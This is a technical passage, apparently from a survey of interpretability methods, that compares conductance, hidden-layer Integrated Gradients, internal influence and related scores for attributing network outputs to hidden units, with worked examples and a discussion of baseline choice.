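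Sundararajan and colleagues measured how unevenly hidden-layer activations change in Inception, an image classifier, as its input brightens. They scaled the brightness of 30 ImageNet photographs from black to full strength and, at each brightness, compared a layer's activations with those for the full-strength photograph. In every layer they plotted, the difference levelled off as the brightness rose. In the deepest of these layers, which has 50,176 units, the cosine distance was below 0.01 once the brightness passed 60 percent. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two lists of activations, but the ordinary distance levelled off too.

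So the deepest layer changes very little over the last 40 percent of the input path, and most of its change comes while the picture is still dark. The hidden layer's path bends because its units change at different times. Uneven speed alone would not bend the path or change any contribution, because the integral depends only on the route. The uneven speed does matter when computing the integral, since equal steps in brightness produce very unequal steps in the hidden layer, with the largest near the start.

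Lundstrom and colleagues note that the hidden path need not be monotone, meaning that an activation may rise and then fall, whereas each input feature on a straight path moves in one direction only. A unit can therefore have nonzero conductance even if it is inactive at both ends of the path. In the product network, suppose we replace $h_2$ with a unit that rises steadily from 0 to 0.5 in the first half of the path and falls back to 0 in the second. The target is then 0 at both ends. The new unit's conductance is $0.125 - 0.375 = -0.25$, because $h_1$ is larger while the unit falls than while it rises, and $h_1$ has a conductance of 0.25. Ablating the new unit at the actual input would change nothing, since its activation is already zero, so its conductance does not predict the effect of ablation.

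Still, every state on the curved path corresponds to some input, while a straight line between the same two hidden states may include states that no input produces. In the original product network, for example, no value of $x$ produces the straight line's midpoint, $(0.5, 0.5)$.

The hidden path is straight in one useful case. Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019), in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, studied a three-layer network that predicts the firing rate of cells in the salamander retina. They wanted the contributions of the 10,368 units in the first hidden layer, and they used each unit's value before its ReLU:

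$$z_j = w_j \cdot s + b_j ,$$

where $s$ is a short clip of the visual stimulus, $w_j$ is the unit's filter and $b_j$ its bias. As the stimulus grows from zero to full strength, $z_j$ changes at the constant rate $w_j \cdot s$. This rate can move outside the integral, which leaves

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = (w_j \cdot s)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j}\,d\alpha .$$

Tanaka and colleagues interpret the first factor as the unit's filtered response to the stimulus and the integral as its effective, stimulus-dependent weight on the output. They assume that a blank stimulus produces no firing, so the contributions add up to the whole predicted firing rate.

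A unit has the same conductance whether it is measured before or after its ReLU. If $h_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_j)$, the ReLU's slope is part of $\partial y/\partial z_j$ when the unit is measured before the ReLU and part of $dh_j/d\alpha$ when it is measured after, so the two integrals are equal. In the product network, the pre-activation $2x - 1$ rises linearly from −1 to 1, and its conductance is again 0.75.

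Melander and colleagues credit Tanaka and colleagues with introducing this method and say that they themselves extended it from the first hidden layer to any layer. The credit is only partly right, because the retinal paper cites *How Important Is a Neuron?* for the idea of splitting a response among hidden neurons. *How Important Is a Neuron?* had already defined the same quantity for any hidden layer.

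### Computing conductance in steps

Software replaces the integral with a sum. Shrikumar and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Place $m$ equally spaced points on the line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$.
2. Run the network on the baseline and on each point, and record the activations of the hidden layer.
3. At each point, run one backward pass to find $\partial y/\partial h_j$ for every unit.
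4. Multiply this gradient by the change in $h_j$ since the previous point, and add up the products.

In symbols, with $h_j^{(k)}$ for the activation at point $k$ and $h_j^{(0)}$ for the activation at the baseline,

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\right|_{k}\left(h_j^{(k)} - h_j^{(k-1)}\right).$$

With only one step, the formula is ActGrad measured from the baseline's activations. More steps correct ActGrad by using the gradient at earlier points. In the product network, four steps give the following:

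| $x$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Term for $h_1$ | Term for $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 × 0.25 = 0 | 0.25 × 0 = 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 × 0.25 = 0 | 0.50 × 0 = 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Sum | | | 0.375 | 0.875 |

The exact values are 0.25 and 0.75, so both estimates are too high. The estimates sum to 1.25, but the target rises by only 1. With ten steps, the estimates are 0.30 and 0.80, which sum to 1.10.

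The error arises because the procedure applies the gradient at the end of each step to the whole step. Here both gradients grow along the path, so the value at the end is always the largest in the step. For an even number of steps, each estimate is too high by $1/(2m)$, so doubling the number of steps halves the error. Averaging the gradients at the two ends of each step is much more accurate. In this example, it gives exactly 0.25 and 0.75 with four steps and needs only one extra backward pass, at the baseline.

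Completeness means that the conductances should sum to $y(x) - y(x')$, so the analyst compares the sum of the estimates with this difference and increases the number of steps if the two differ too much. A good match does not guarantee that each score is accurate, since errors in different units can cancel.

It is less clear how many steps a real network needs. Melander and colleagues use ten, fewer than the 20 to 300 recommended for attributions to the input. Shrikumar and colleagues compared ten steps with 100 in a small classifier of handwritten digits, by testing how well the contributions predicted the effect of ablating groups of units. The average error changed by less than 0.2 percent in both layers they tested. But ActGrad did about equally well, so the path mattered little in this test, and the result doesn't show that ten steps are enough for a network with strong saturation.

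### Running time

The procedure needs one backward pass per step, regardless of the number of hidden units. For the digit classifier, Shrikumar and colleagues report 564 seconds with ten steps and 1,083 seconds with 100. Multiplying the gradient by the difference from the baseline took about 14 seconds, and DeepLIFT, an earlier method that compares activations with a reference but computes no integral, took 14 to 15. Ten times as many steps took less than twice as long, which suggests that roughly 500 seconds of each run did not depend on the number of steps. Shrikumar and colleagues say that their code processed one image at a time and that better batching would speed it up.

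Melander and colleagues timed much larger networks. They compared ten-step Integrated Gradients with activation times a normalised gradient, a variant of ActGrad:

| Network | Ten-step Integrated Gradients | Activation times normalised gradient |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, per image | 293 ms | 93 ms |
| Gemma-3n, per input of 128 tokens | about 8 s | about 0.72 s |

The ResNet-50 times cover all 16 of the network's blocks. For the 50,000 images in the dataset, Integrated Gradients, the more careful method, took 4.1 hours and activation times gradient took 1.3 hours, so Integrated Gradients is practical for a classifier of this size. It took only about three times as long despite using ten steps, perhaps because both methods spend the same time on tasks such as loading the images. On Gemma-3n, a language model with 5.44 billion parameters, the ratio was about eleven, close to the number of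 steps. The choice of layer did not affect the time on Gemma-3n, and longer texts added little. For an input of 4,096 tokens, Melander and colleagues project about 11 seconds for Integrated Gradients and 1 second for activation times gradient. On this model they timed the calculation but did not analyse the contributions.

### Tracing contributions back to the input

The path integral is fast because it finds the column totals of the table without computing the entries. But only the entries connect a unit's contribution to particular parts of the input.

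To visualize what a filter in the Inception network responds to, Dhamdhere and colleagues computed the filter's conductance from each pixel and brightened or darkened the photograph accordingly. A filter in an early layer highlighted glare in two photographs, and a filter in a middle layer highlighted red areas in two others. These filters had high conductance for images with different labels, so they appear to detect properties that many kinds of object share.

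They applied the same idea to words in their review classifier. For the sentence "this is not good", they found three filters with high conductance from the words "not good". They then ran the network on about 4,000 sentences from film reviews and selected those in which any of the three had high conductance. Many contained a negation or a weakened claim, such as "if not memorable", though there were some stray errors. A similar search starting from "not bad" found filters that seemed to respond more narrowly to negation. Dhamdhere and colleagues concluded that the network has filters dedicated to negation. Their evidence is a list of high-scoring sentences, without a count of the negations that the filters missed, so it supports only the weaker claim that negation is one of the things these filters respond to.

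Computing the whole table takes a backward pass for every hidden unit at every step, which is far too slow for a large layer. A map for one channel is much faster to compute. The software backpropagates the gradient from the target to the hidden layer, sets it to zero for all other channels, and backpropagates the rest to the pixels.

Melander and colleagues show that ActGrad has a table of its own. Its entries are

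$$A_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)\left.\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\right|_{x}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The difference from $C_{ij}$ is that the derivative of the target stays fixed at its value for the actual input, while the derivative of the hidden unit still varies along the path. Without the fixed factor, the entry is simply the Integrated Gradients attribution with $h_j$ as the target. By completeness, these attributions sum over the input features to $h_j - h'_j$, where $h'_j$ is the unit's activation for the baseline input. Multiplying by the fixed derivative gives

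$$\sum_i A_{ij} = (h_j - h'_j)\left.\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\right|_{x} = \mathrm{ActGrad}_j .$$

The match fails if the analyst sets $h'_j$ to zero but the unit is active for the baseline input. Summing the entries over the hidden units instead gives each input feature a new, hybrid score, and these scores generally lack completeness.

For their own pictures, Melander and colleagues used neither table. They fixed both derivatives at the actual input, which removes the integral and makes the maps cheaper:

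$$B_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)\left.\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x}.$$

All three tables agree when the network is linear along the path. In a nonlinear network, the columns of $B$ generally do not sum to the conductances, and saturation can affect both derivatives. Melander and colleagues had already selected the important channels with Integrated Gradients, so they expected little harm from using maps that take less computation. They kept only the positive values, smoothed them to reduce noise and raised the contrast. The maps are therefore better evidence of where a group of channels responds than of how much each pixel adds to the output.

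An analyst may also want to start from part of the image and ask which hidden units connect it to the label. Lundstrom and colleagues answer this by adding up only the rows for a chosen region $S$:

$$C_{S,j} = \sum_{i \in S} C_{ij} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}(x_i - x'_i)\,d\alpha .$$

The inner sum is the rate at which $h_j$ changes when only the pixels in the region move towards their final values, so the program can estimate it without computing the separate derivatives. At each point on the path, it nudges the pixels in the region, runs the network forward again, and records how much every hidden unit changes. It then multiplies these changes by the gradient from the backward pass and rescales them to account for the size of the nudge. As a check on accuracy, Lundstrom and colleagues compute the scores for the region and for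 the rest of the image. The two should add up to the conductance.

They tested the scores on a photograph of two traffic lights, using the classifier ResNet-152. The region was a box around the right-hand light, where most of the pixel attribution lay. They ranked the units of one convolutional layer in two ways, by their scores for the region and by their conductance for the whole image, and set the top 1 percent to zero:

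| Units set to zero | Confidence in the label | Attribution map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9809 | Mostly on the right-hand light |
| Top 1 percent by region score | 0.9958 | Moves to the left-hand light |
| Top 1 percent by conductance | 0.9391 | Scattered mixture of positive and negative |

Removing the units tied to the right-hand light slightly increased the network's confidence, presumably because the other light was enough to identify the label. When Lundstrom and colleagues removed more units in the same order, confidence stayed high until about half the layer was gone. It fell quickly when they removed units in the order given by conductance.

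The region scores picked out a different set of units from the conductances, and those units had a more local effect. The change in the map is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because Integrated Gradients produced both the ranking and the map. The confidence figures do not have this problem, but they come from a single photograph.

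## Straight lines in activation space and other averaged gradients

Several other scores average a hidden unit's gradient along a path, and some have names that are easy to confuse with conductance. They differ from conductance in the path or in what they multiply the gradients by. The product network from the previous section shows the effect of each choice. Its units are $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = \max(0, 2x - 1)$, and its target is $y = h_1 h_2$. Both units are 0 at the baseline $x' = 0$, and both units and the target are 1 at $x = 1$.

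### A straight line between two hidden states

The most direct way to apply Integrated Gradients to a hidden layer is to treat the layer as the input. Lucas, Lerma and colleagues (2022), in *RSI-Grad-CAM*, describe this as a workaround for a method designed for pixels. The analyst runs the network on the baseline and on the actual input, records the hidden activations $h'$ and $h$, and moves in a straight line from one to the other:

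$$\mathrm{SL}_j = (h_j - h'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\big(h' + t(h - h')\big)\,dt .$$

$G$ is again the part of the network after the hidden layer. In the product network, the line runs from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, so both activations equal $t$. Each unit's gradient is the other unit's activation, which averages 0.5, so each unit scores 0.5. Conductance gave 0.25 and 0.75 because $h_2$ stays at zero for the first half of the input path, whereas both activations rise together along the straight line.

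Both pairs of scores sum to 1, which Lucas and colleagues explain with the gradient theorem from vector calculus. Under this theorem, adding up gradient times step for every variable along a curve gives a total that depends only on the curve's two ends. Every path from $h'$ to $h$ therefore gives the same total, and the path affects only how that total is divided among the units.

Lucas and colleagues warn that the properties used to justify Integrated Gradients then hold only for $G$, not for the whole network. As a result, the scores from straight-line hidden IG in the product network depend on whether the analyst measures the second unit before or after its ReLU, while conductance is the same either way. Before the ReLU, the second unit's value is $2x - 1$, which rises steadily from −1 to 1 while $h_1$ rises steadily from 0 to 1. The input therefore moves the two units along a straight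 line, so straight-line hidden IG now gives 0.25 and 0.75, the same as conductance. The two methods also agree on the pre-ReLU values in the first hidden layer of any network where those values are weighted sums of the inputs plus a bias.

One argument for the straight line uses a change of coordinates. If you rotate the axes of the hidden layer so that one points from $h'$ to $h$, only that coordinate changes along the line, so it receives all the credit. On a curved path, other coordinates can change and return to their starting values, and may receive credit too.

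Lucas and colleagues used the input path for their own heat maps. They multiplied the gradient by the change in activation at each step, summed these products along the path, and averaged the sums over the positions of a channel. This average is the channel's mean conductance, although they present it as a new quantity. They then multiplied it by the channel's activations, as Grad-CAM does with its averaged gradient. The activation therefore enters the calculation twice, and the values in the map do not sum to the target.

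The maps do show that integration helps with saturation. VGG-19, an image classifier, labelled a photograph of guitar picks with 100 percent probability. The Grad-CAM map was too faint to see, while the integrated version clearly highlighted the picks. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that using the score before the final probability step also reduces this saturation. They also discarded units with a negative integrated gradient or a fall in activation, so the path is only one possible reason their maps looked sharper.

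### Moving one unit at a time

A path can also change one unit and leave the rest of the layer at its actual values. As in the section on activation times gradient, let $\varphi(t)$ be the target when unit $j$ has the value $t$ and every other unit keeps its actual value. Averaging the slope of $\varphi$ from $h'_j$ to $h_j$ and multiplying by the distance gives

$$(h_j - h'_j)\int_0^1 \varphi'\big(h'_j + t(h_j - h'_j)\big)\,dt = \varphi(h_j) - \varphi(h'_j).$$

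This is the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the right-hand side is the unit's ablation effect. The equality is exact, even for ReLU networks, because $\varphi$ remains continuous at their kinks.

Two forward passes give the right-hand side directly, without computing the integral. The identity shows that the whole difference between ActGrad and ablation comes from using the slope at $h_j$ for the entire distance. Averaging gradients would eliminate this difference if the other units stayed fixed. Conductance and straight-line hidden IG change those units as well, so neither measures single-unit ablation exactly, no matter how many steps they use.

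In the product network, $h_2$ stays at 1 while $h_1$ moves from 0 to 1. The slope is 1 throughout, so $h_1$ scores 1, and $h_2$ scores 1 by the same reasoning. The scores sum to 2, although the target rises by only 1. The gradient theorem does not apply because the two integrals follow different lines. One starts at $(0, 1)$ and the other at $(1, 0)$, and neither is the baseline state.

The total becomes correct if the units move one after the other along a single path. From $(0, 0)$, raising $h_1$ first adds nothing and then raising $h_2$ adds 1, so the scores are 0 and 1. The opposite order gives 1 and 0. Averaging over both orders gives each unit 0.5. This is the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, a player's average added value over all possible orders of joining. It matches straight-line hidden IG here, but the two can differ. For the target $h_1^2 h_2$, the straight line gives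 $2/3$ and $1/3$, while the Shapley value is still 0.5 for each unit.

At the other extreme, all the units can move together from $h'$ to $h$, which is straight-line hidden IG. Its attributions sum to the effect of ablating the whole layer. Shrikumar and colleagues note that conductance has this property too, but that the sum generally doesn't match the effect of ablation when only some of the units return to their reference values.

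### Internal influence

Internal influence is an averaged gradient without any multiplication by activation. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, defined it for any collection of inputs whose treatment by the network the analyst wants to explain. If $P(x)$ is the weight of input $x$ in the collection, the influence of unit $j$ is

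$$\int \left.\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\right|_{x} P(x)\,dx .$$

The collection might be all pictures of cats, or a single picture, in which case the score is just the gradient. It might also be the points on the line from a baseline to one input. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with this last version:

$$\mathrm{Infl}_j = \int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\right|_{x' + \alpha(x - x')} d\alpha .$$

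In the product network, the gradient for $h_1$ is $h_2$, which is zero in the first half of the path and averages 0.5 in the second half, so its average over the whole path is 0.25. The gradient for $h_2$ is $h_1$, which averages 0.5.

Dhamdhere and colleagues objected that internal influence can have the wrong sign. In a network with one hidden unit, $h = -x$, and the target $y = h$, the target falls from 0 to −1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. The unit is the only one in its layer, so it accounts for the whole fall. Conductance gives it −1, but its internal influence is +1 because the gradient of $y$ with respect to $h$ is 1 everywhere. Dhamdhere and colleagues admit that the example is a caricature, but report that they found incorrect signs in their review classifier too.

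Shrikumar and colleagues point out that rescaling a unit causes a similar problem. Suppose we replace $h_2$ with $u = 10h_2$ and change the target to $h_1 u / 10$. The network computes the same output for every input, but the internal influence of the second unit falls from 0.5 to 0.05. Its conductance stays at 0.75, because a gradient ten times smaller is multiplied by a change in activation ten times larger.

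Leino and colleagues replied that these objections assume completeness, and that there is no reason to require it of a measure of influence. They define attribution as how much of the output belongs to a unit, and influence as how sensitive the output is to that unit. They add that even some attribution measures used in game theory don't satisfy completeness. They cite an analysis of two such measures, only one of which satisfies it. Which of the two is appropriate depends on how statistically independent the inputs are.

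Their derivation of the formula makes the disagreement precise. It starts from three requirements:

- In a linear model, the influence of a variable is its coefficient.
- If two functions have the same gradient for a variable at every point in the collection, the variable has the same influence in both.
- The influence over a mixture of collections is the weighted average of the influences over each.

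At any single point, a function has the same gradient as some linear function, so the first two requirements force the influence at that point to equal the gradient. The third extends this to an average over the collection. In the example with $y = h$, the coefficient is 1 whatever the value of $h$, so the influence is +1, which correctly describes the effect of a small increase in $h$ but not how much $h$ contributed to the output of −1. An analyst who wants to measure contributions should therefore not use internal influence.

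It can still be a good way to find units that matter to a whole class. Leino and colleagues studied why VGG-16 labels certain cars "sports car" rather than "convertible" by measuring each channel's influence on the difference between the two scores. The most influential channel in one middle layer responded mainly to the tops of the cars, where the two classes are likely to differ.

In another experiment, Leino and colleagues averaged gradients over images of one class and kept only the units with the strongest positive and negative influence in a layer of 4,096, setting the rest to zero. The smaller network only had to decide whether an image belonged to that class. It recognised 71 percent of the chainsaws, compared with 14 percent for the full network and 21 percent when activation determined which units to keep. The pattern was the same for the other four classes they report, and none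 of the networks produced false positives. They tried many combinations of positive and negative units and reported the best, which inflates the results, although they also reported the best activation-based networks. Because they averaged over real images of a class, the experiment provides little evidence about the version that averages along a path from a black image.

### Multiplying by the total change

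The simplest repair for internal influence is to multiply it by the unit's total change in activation:

$$(h_j - h'_j)\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\right|_{x' + \alpha(x - x')} d\alpha .$$

This fixes the sign in the example with $h = -x$, because the average gradient is 1 and the total change is −1. It also removes the dependence on scale. The formula closely resembles the one for straight-line hidden IG, but its gradients come from the input path. It also resembles conductance, but conductance multiplies the gradient by the change in activation at each step, before averaging.

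The difference from conductance is a covariance. Write $g(\alpha)$ for the gradient at each point of the input path and $r(\alpha) = dh_j/d\alpha$ for the rate at which the activation changes. The average of $r$ is the total change $h_j - h'_j$. Since the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance,

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = (h_j - h'_j)\int_0^1 g\,d\alpha + \mathrm{Cov}(g, r).$$

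In the product network, $h_1$ rises at a constant rate, so the covariance is zero and both methods give 0.25. But $h_2$ rises only in the second half of the path, where its gradient averages 0.75, compared with 0.5 over the whole path. Its conductance is therefore 0.75 and its score is 0.5, and the difference is the covariance, 0.25. The scores for $h_1$ and $h_2$ sum to 0.75, leaving a quarter of the change in the target unexplained.

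The covariance is zero whenever the activation changes at a constant rate or the gradient stays constant. Tanaka and colleagues measured the first hidden layer of their retina model before the ReLU, where the activation changes at a constant rate, so the simplified formula they used equals conductance. The same formula applied after the ReLU would generally give different scores.

Integrated Grad-CAM, a heat-map method that Lucas and colleagues compare with theirs, multiplies the gradient at each point on the input path by the change in activation up to that point. Without its averaging over positions and its ReLU, the method amounts to averaging ActGrad along the path. In the product network, each unit would get $5/24$, or about 0.21.

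### The scores side by side

| Score | Where the gradients come from | What multiplies them | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActGrad | The actual state | Total change | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ablation to zero (one-unit path) | A line that moves one unit | Total change | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Straight-line hidden IG | A straight line from $h'$ to $h$ | Total change | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Conductance | The input path | Change at each step | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
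| Internal influence | The input path | Nothing | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Averaged gradient times difference | The input path | Total change | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

ActGrad and ablation agree in this network because the target is linear in each unit when the other stays fixed. Both methods attribute the full output to each unit, since the product is zero when either unit is zero. Internal influence equals the averaged gradient times the change in activation only because both activations rise by exactly 1.

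The columns of the table measure different things, so the table does not show that any one of them is right. Removing either unit has an effect of 1. Conductance measures how the units built up the output as the input moved away from the baseline. Straight-line hidden IG divides the output using only the two end states and the later layers, not the route between those states.

### States that no input produces

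All these scores except ActGrad use the network's behaviour away from the actual input. As the previous section showed, the straight line may pass through hidden states that no input produces. The input path avoids such states, but for images it usually consists of darkened photographs, for example at 30 percent brightness, and training may have included few of these.

Leino and colleagues consider a network's behaviour outside the training distribution unpredictable, so their second requirement excludes it from the score. They criticise Integrated Gradients for not excluding it. But internal influence has the same problem when the inputs it averages over are a line of darkened photographs.

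A small change to the product network shows how much the unreachable states can matter. Let

$$q = h_2 - \max(0,\, 2h_1 - 1), \qquad y = h_1 h_2 + q^2 .$$

$h_2$ equals $\max(0, 2h_1 - 1)$ for every input, so $q$ is zero and the output is the same as before. The slope of $q^2$ is also zero at these states, so ActGrad, conductance and internal influence do not change. Straight-line hidden IG changes from 0.5 for each unit to 0 for $h_1$ and 1 for $h_2$. The ablation effects fall from 1 to 0 because setting either unit to zero removes the product but makes $q^2$ equal to 1.

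Following the input path only partly removes the dependence on unreachable states. If the extra term is $q/4$ instead of $q^2$, the output is still the same for every input, but the conductances change from 0.25 and 0.75 to 0 and 1. The partial derivative for $h_2$ measures the effect of changing $h_2$ while holding $h_1$ fixed, which no change in $x$ can do. Every state on the input path is reachable, but the gradient there also depends on the output at nearby unreachable states.

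Unreachable states are a defect only for some purposes. Ablation usually creates one, so a score meant to predict the effects of ablation needs to take them into account. There is more reason to prefer the input path when the goal is to explain how the network handles ordinary inputs.

### The same methods under other names

Software libraries add to the confusion. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, part of the documentation for an open-source library of attribution methods, covers most of the scores discussed here:

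| Score | Name in Captum |
|---|---|
| ActGrad with a zero baseline | Layer Gradient X Activation |
| Ablation | Layer Feature Ablation |
| Straight-line hidden IG | Layer Integrated Gradients |
| Conductance | Layer Conductance |
| Internal influence | Internal Influence |
| Averaged gradient times difference | Layer GradientSHAP, with one baseline and no added noise |

Neuron Integrated Gradients is the most misleading name. Shrikumar and colleagues used it for conductance, but in Captum it means ordinary Integrated Gradients with one hidden unit as the target. Captum's version shows which pixels activate the unit but does not measure the unit's effect on the output. Neuron Conductance divides a unit's conductance among the pixels.

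Internal Influence takes its gradients along the input path and does not multiply them by the change in activation. Captum's *Layer Attribution* describes it as similar to Integrated Gradients with the layer as input, but these differences make that description a better fit for Layer Integrated Gradients.

In Captum's code, Layer Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from the layer's activations for the baseline to its activations for the actual input. It records both sets of activations, then runs the network repeatedly on the actual input, each time overwriting the layer's activations with a point on that line. In a network with shortcuts, the values that bypass the layer therefore stay as they are for the actual input. Layer Conductance changes the input itself, so those values change along with the layer.

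Layer GradientSHAP picks random points on the input path, five by default, and multiplies the gradient at each point by the layer's total change in activation. Captum also offers a convergence check, which assumes that the scores should sum to nearly the full change in the output. For a hidden layer, that assumption can fail however many points the analyst uses. In the product network, the sum would converge to 0.75 instead of 1, and the missing 0.25 is the covariance. The documentation states that the method assumes a linear explanation, and the gap would disappear if that assumption held.

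TruLens, another library, uses the name InternalInfluence for a family of methods. According to TruLens' *Attribution Methods*, InternalInfluence multiplies the averaged gradient by the activation by default, so it differs from the measure that Leino and colleagues defined. Setting `multiply_activation=False` restores their measure. The default is ActGrad when the collection is a single input, and the averaged gradient times the activation when the collection is a line of inputs from the baseline. TruLens' IntegratedGradients class applies only to the network's input, so it computes neither conductance nor straight-line hidden IG.

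## Choosing a baseline for a hidden layer

A contribution compares the network's actual state with some other state, which the analyst has to choose. Suppose a hidden unit has an activation of 2, and the target rises by 3 whenever that activation rises by 1. The unit's contribution is then $3(2 - h'_j)$, whether the analyst uses ActGrad, straight-line hidden IG or ablation to $h'_j$. Only the baseline makes a difference, as these invented values show:

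| Baseline | $h'_j$ | Contribution | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 6 | The effect of the unit being on instead of off |
| Response to a black image | 1 | 3 | The effect of this picture compared with no picture |
| Mean over a dataset | 3 | −3 | The effect of the unit's departure from its usual value |
| Response to a matched input | 2 | 0 | The effect of the one detail that differs between two inputs |
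| Responses to many inputs | 1 to 5, mean 3 | −3 on average | The effect of this input compared with a range of others |

Depending on the baseline, the same unit on the same input can appear to raise the target, lower it or have no effect. For images, there are at least informal reasons to prefer one baseline to another. For hidden layers, Lucas and colleagues asked what set of activations could represent the absence of a feature, but left the question open. Other researchers who use Integrated Gradients between hidden layers have admitted that they have no principled way to choose a baseline.

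### Zero activation

Zero is a natural baseline for a ReLU unit that detects a feature, because the unit outputs zero when it doesn't detect that feature. Lundstrom and colleagues set units to zero in their experiments for this reason.

This argument does not apply to the many units in language models that can be positive or negative. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied four models with such units, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. In these models, each unit in the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer block that processes each token separately, multiplies a gate by a linear term, and the product can have either sign. Suppose such a unit usually lies between −3 and −1, and the target again rises by 3 whenever the activation rises by 1. When the activation is −1, a zero baseline gives the unit a contribution of −3, although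 the unit is at the top of its usual range and the target is higher than it would be at the unit's usual value. With a baseline of −2, the contribution is +3.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* calls zero an arbitrary value for this reason. Setting a component to zero can also disturb the rest of the network. In a transformer, every component reads from the same residual stream, so zeroing even an irrelevant one can give later components inputs unlike any they received in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a pruned model had to keep more components to perform well when the missing ones were replaced with zeros rather than means.

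### The response to a baseline input

Another option is to run the network on a baseline input and use the hidden layer's activations as the baseline. Conductance always uses this baseline, because its path starts from an input. The other methods can use any list of activations as the baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a baseline input that gives a neutral prediction and contains no signal, such as a black image or, for text, a list of zeros in place of each word's embedding (the numbers that represent the word). A neutral prediction isn't enough because an adversarial image, which someone has altered to fool the network, might produce one too. The attributions would then reflect those alterations as well as the image being explained.

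A black baseline image hides the contribution of anything black. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a blackbird, whose black pixels get no attribution because they are the same in the baseline and the photograph. Likewise, a hidden unit that detects a dark patch is already active for the black image, and its activation stays constant along the path if its part of the photograph is black. Its conductance is then zero, even if the network uses it to recognise the bird. With a zero baseline, ActGrad could give this unit a large contribution. Using a white image instead would reveal the contribution of the dark patch but hide that of white patches.

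*Best of both worlds* (2021) lists several other inputs whose hidden activations can serve as a baseline, including random noise and the average or median of many images. It also describes choosing a baseline without an input, by finding an activation close to the actual one that makes the network's prediction as uncertain as possible. This defines a neutral hidden state more directly, but there may be no image that produces that activation.

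The blackbird problem also arises in text. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) measures how much each token in a sentence contributes to the new representation of a chosen token in BERT, a language model. One of its baselines replaces every token's representation with that of the chosen token. The chosen token does not change, so its contribution to itself is always measured as zero. Suzuki, Hino and Murata had to estimate this contribution separately, either from the results with a zero baseline or from the attention weights.

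### The dataset mean

With the mean as the baseline, a contribution measures the effect of a unit's departure from its usual value. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains how this differs from zero by splitting a component's output into two parts:

$$h_j(x) = \mu_j + \delta_j(x).$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the unit's mean output and $\delta_j(x)$ is the departure from it on input $x$. Replacing the unit's output with zero removes both parts, while replacing it with the mean removes only the departure. If a unit's activation is 5 for every input and its weight on the target is 3, its contribution is 15 measured from a zero baseline and 0 measured from the mean. Both numbers are useful, because removing the unit would lower the target by 15, but the unit does not help distinguish one input from another and a constant could replace it.

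Zero and mean baselines are nearly the same when the mean is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared how much accuracy language models lost when units were set to zero and when they were set to a mean taken from grammatical sentences. The two losses had a correlation between 0.988 and 0.999 in five models, but those models had mean activations of about 0.0001 or less. The correlation fell to 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2, whose means are often well away from zero. The high correlations are therefore weak evidence about whether the choice of baseline matters, and the GPT-2 result suggests that it does.

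The mean can also be a state that no input produces. For example, a layer might have one unit for cats and one for dogs, with activations $(4, 0)$ for a cat and $(0, 4)$ for a dog. If the dataset has equal numbers of each, the mean is $(2, 2)$. Suppose the target is $|h_1 - h_2|$, which measures how clearly the picture shows one animal and not the other. The target is 4 for every picture but 0 at the mean. For a picture of a cat, straight-line hidden IG from the mean gives each unit a contribution of 2. These contributions add up to the target's rise from 0 to 4, which no change of picture could cause.

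### Why the means of different layers do not fit together

Suppose an analyst uses the mean as the baseline in every layer. The contributions in one layer will then generally have a different total from those in the next, because a nonlinear layer's mean output is not its output for the mean input. One ReLU and two inputs are enough to show this. Let $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ and $y = 10h$:

| | $z$ | $h$ | $y$ |
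|---|---|---|---|
| First input | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second input | 4 | 4 | 40 |
| Mean | 1 | 2 | 20 |

The mean of $z$ is 1, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(1) = 1$, but the mean of $h$ is 2. For the second input, the contribution of $h$ measured from its mean is $10 \times (4 - 2) = 20$, while that of $z$ is $40 - 10 = 30$, because $y$ is 10 when $z$ is 1. The two contributions should be equal, because $z$ affects the target only through $h$.

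The problem gets worse when the analyst traces contributions back one layer at a time. The contribution of 20 is for a change in $h$ from 2 to 4, so the next step back should account for that change of 2. But moving $z$ from its mean to its actual value changes $h$ by 3. Each step is complete on its own, but the second accounts for a different change in $h$ from the one used in the first.

A ReLU is convex, so the mean of its outputs is never lower than its output at the mean input. The two are equal if all the inputs lie on the same side of zero. In a deep network, later weights can be negative, so the difference in the target can be positive or negative.

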